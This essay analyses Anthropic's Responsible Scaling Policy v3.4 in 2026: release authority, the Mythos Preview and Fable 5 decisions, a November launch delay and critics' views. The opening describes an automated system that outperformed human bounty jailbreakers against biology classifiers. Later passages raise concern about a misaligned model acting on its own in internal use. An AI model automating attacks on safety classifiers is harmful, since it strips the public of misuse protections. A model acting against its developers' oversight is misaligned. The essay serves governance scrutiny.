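When Anthropic set the red-teaming goal in February, it was only moderately confident of meeting it. It then built an automated system and compared it with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers for a bounty between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The system beat the best human attack in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs ran for weeks or months.

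Anthropic can now find weaknesses much faster before a release. But the result suggests that a skilled attacker could automate the same work, as AISI did earlier in the year. Anthropic plans to publish more details, which outsiders will need in order to judge whether the comparison was fair.

The data retention goal ended less clearly. Anthropic decided in May not to replace it with another dated goal, because it thought its internal processes would keep the work moving. It continued the work a month later by introducing the 30-day storage rule for its most capable models.

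The remaining goal is a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help. Anthropic plans to start by having it investigate cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system could help a great deal with cases like the 2025 espionage campaign, which took ten days to investigate.

### Who can approve or stop a release

Under version 3.4, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any release.

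The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. The board also approves changes to the RSP, after consulting the trust.

The RSP gives Safeguards no formal power to block a release. Its staff can supply evidence, and can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, they can send it to a board member. But staff who think a release is unwise, though not a violation, can't veto it. Anthropic may have internal launch rules that give Safeguards more power, but it hasn't published any.

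When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it has to publish an analysis, which can be part of the system card. The full Risk Report doesn't have to come before a release and may follow months later.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The two best-known release decisions of 2026 had different results, although the models were of the same class.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
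| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | April 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Who could use it | Organizations that Anthropic selected | The general public |
| Main way of limiting misuse | Choosing the users | Classifiers that passed flagged requests to a weaker model |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the RSP didn't require this, since version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's best-known decision not to release a model widely therefore fell largely outside its main release policy. The decision reflects well on the company's judgment, but it also gives readers less reason to rely on the policy to predict what Anthropic will do.

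The decision to release Fable 5 in June depended much more on Safeguards' work. The classifiers are the main difference between Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, so the case for a public release rested largely on the red-teaming before launch and the wide safety margin in biology.

The US government's export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model three days later, amounted to the veto that Safeguards lacks.

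Anthropic's regular *Risk Report* (2026) covering Mythos 5 came out in August, two months after the model's release. In it, the company judges that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use it than when Anthropic uses it internally. The company considers its protections only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm from customers' use.

### The delayed release of November 2026

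At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the clearest sign that Safeguards' evidence can stop a launch. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic planned to spend six weeks improving its protections, and Amodei said it might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

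Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. This makes sense because the company worries about what a model might do on its own as well as about misuse by customers.

The passage Johnson quotes doesn't define the standard the classifiers failed to meet. Without a number or a description of the test, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic improved the classifiers enough or decided it had waited long enough. Outside evaluators may be better able to tell, because Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to an employee's.

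### Did Anthropic weaken its policy?

Critics of version 3 most often object that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make good arguments, but it judges their quality itself.

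Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped developing models while less careful companies continued, those companies would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said in February that this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

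The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. This was becoming a practical problem by early 2026. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

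In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund find these reasons largely convincing. They were initially rather negative about the change, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and the footnote would have let it continue anyway. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

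Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitment to future ones, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model. Because other companies had copied earlier versions of the RSP, Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

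The November delay is some evidence against the pessimists, because Anthropic held back a model when no rule forced it to. It also complicates the company's own argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei answers that a company can put pressure on its competitors by showing that responsible practices are possible. But six weeks is a short delay. Holding back a model for a year while competitors catch up is much harder, and the old promise would have mattered most then.

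### Who checks the checkers?

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make itself more accountable without much burden, for example by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Version 3.4 has no such rule, so the people who run the company can still approve most releases by themselves.

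Anthropic has made some progress on outside scrutiny since Williams and Freund wrote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review, and the embedded evaluators may see problems before a release. Amodei also proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation. By contrast, the August Risk Report's review by Claude is hardly independent, though it might catch errors in the reasoning.

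Even a perfect review of this kind would leave out most of what Safeguards does. The RSP covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival, and leaves fraud, stalking, self-harm and other everyday problems to the Usage Policy and separate research. This focus is defensible, since a single policy can't cover everything and a catastrophe might be impossible to reverse. But as a result, Anthropic has no published rule for how badly a model must do on everyday harms before its release is delayed.

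In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 despite the weaknesses it had found in conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a fix that covered only its own app. By contrast, if Anthropic had knowingly released the models with biology classifiers weaker than its original ones, it would have broken a commitment in the RSP.
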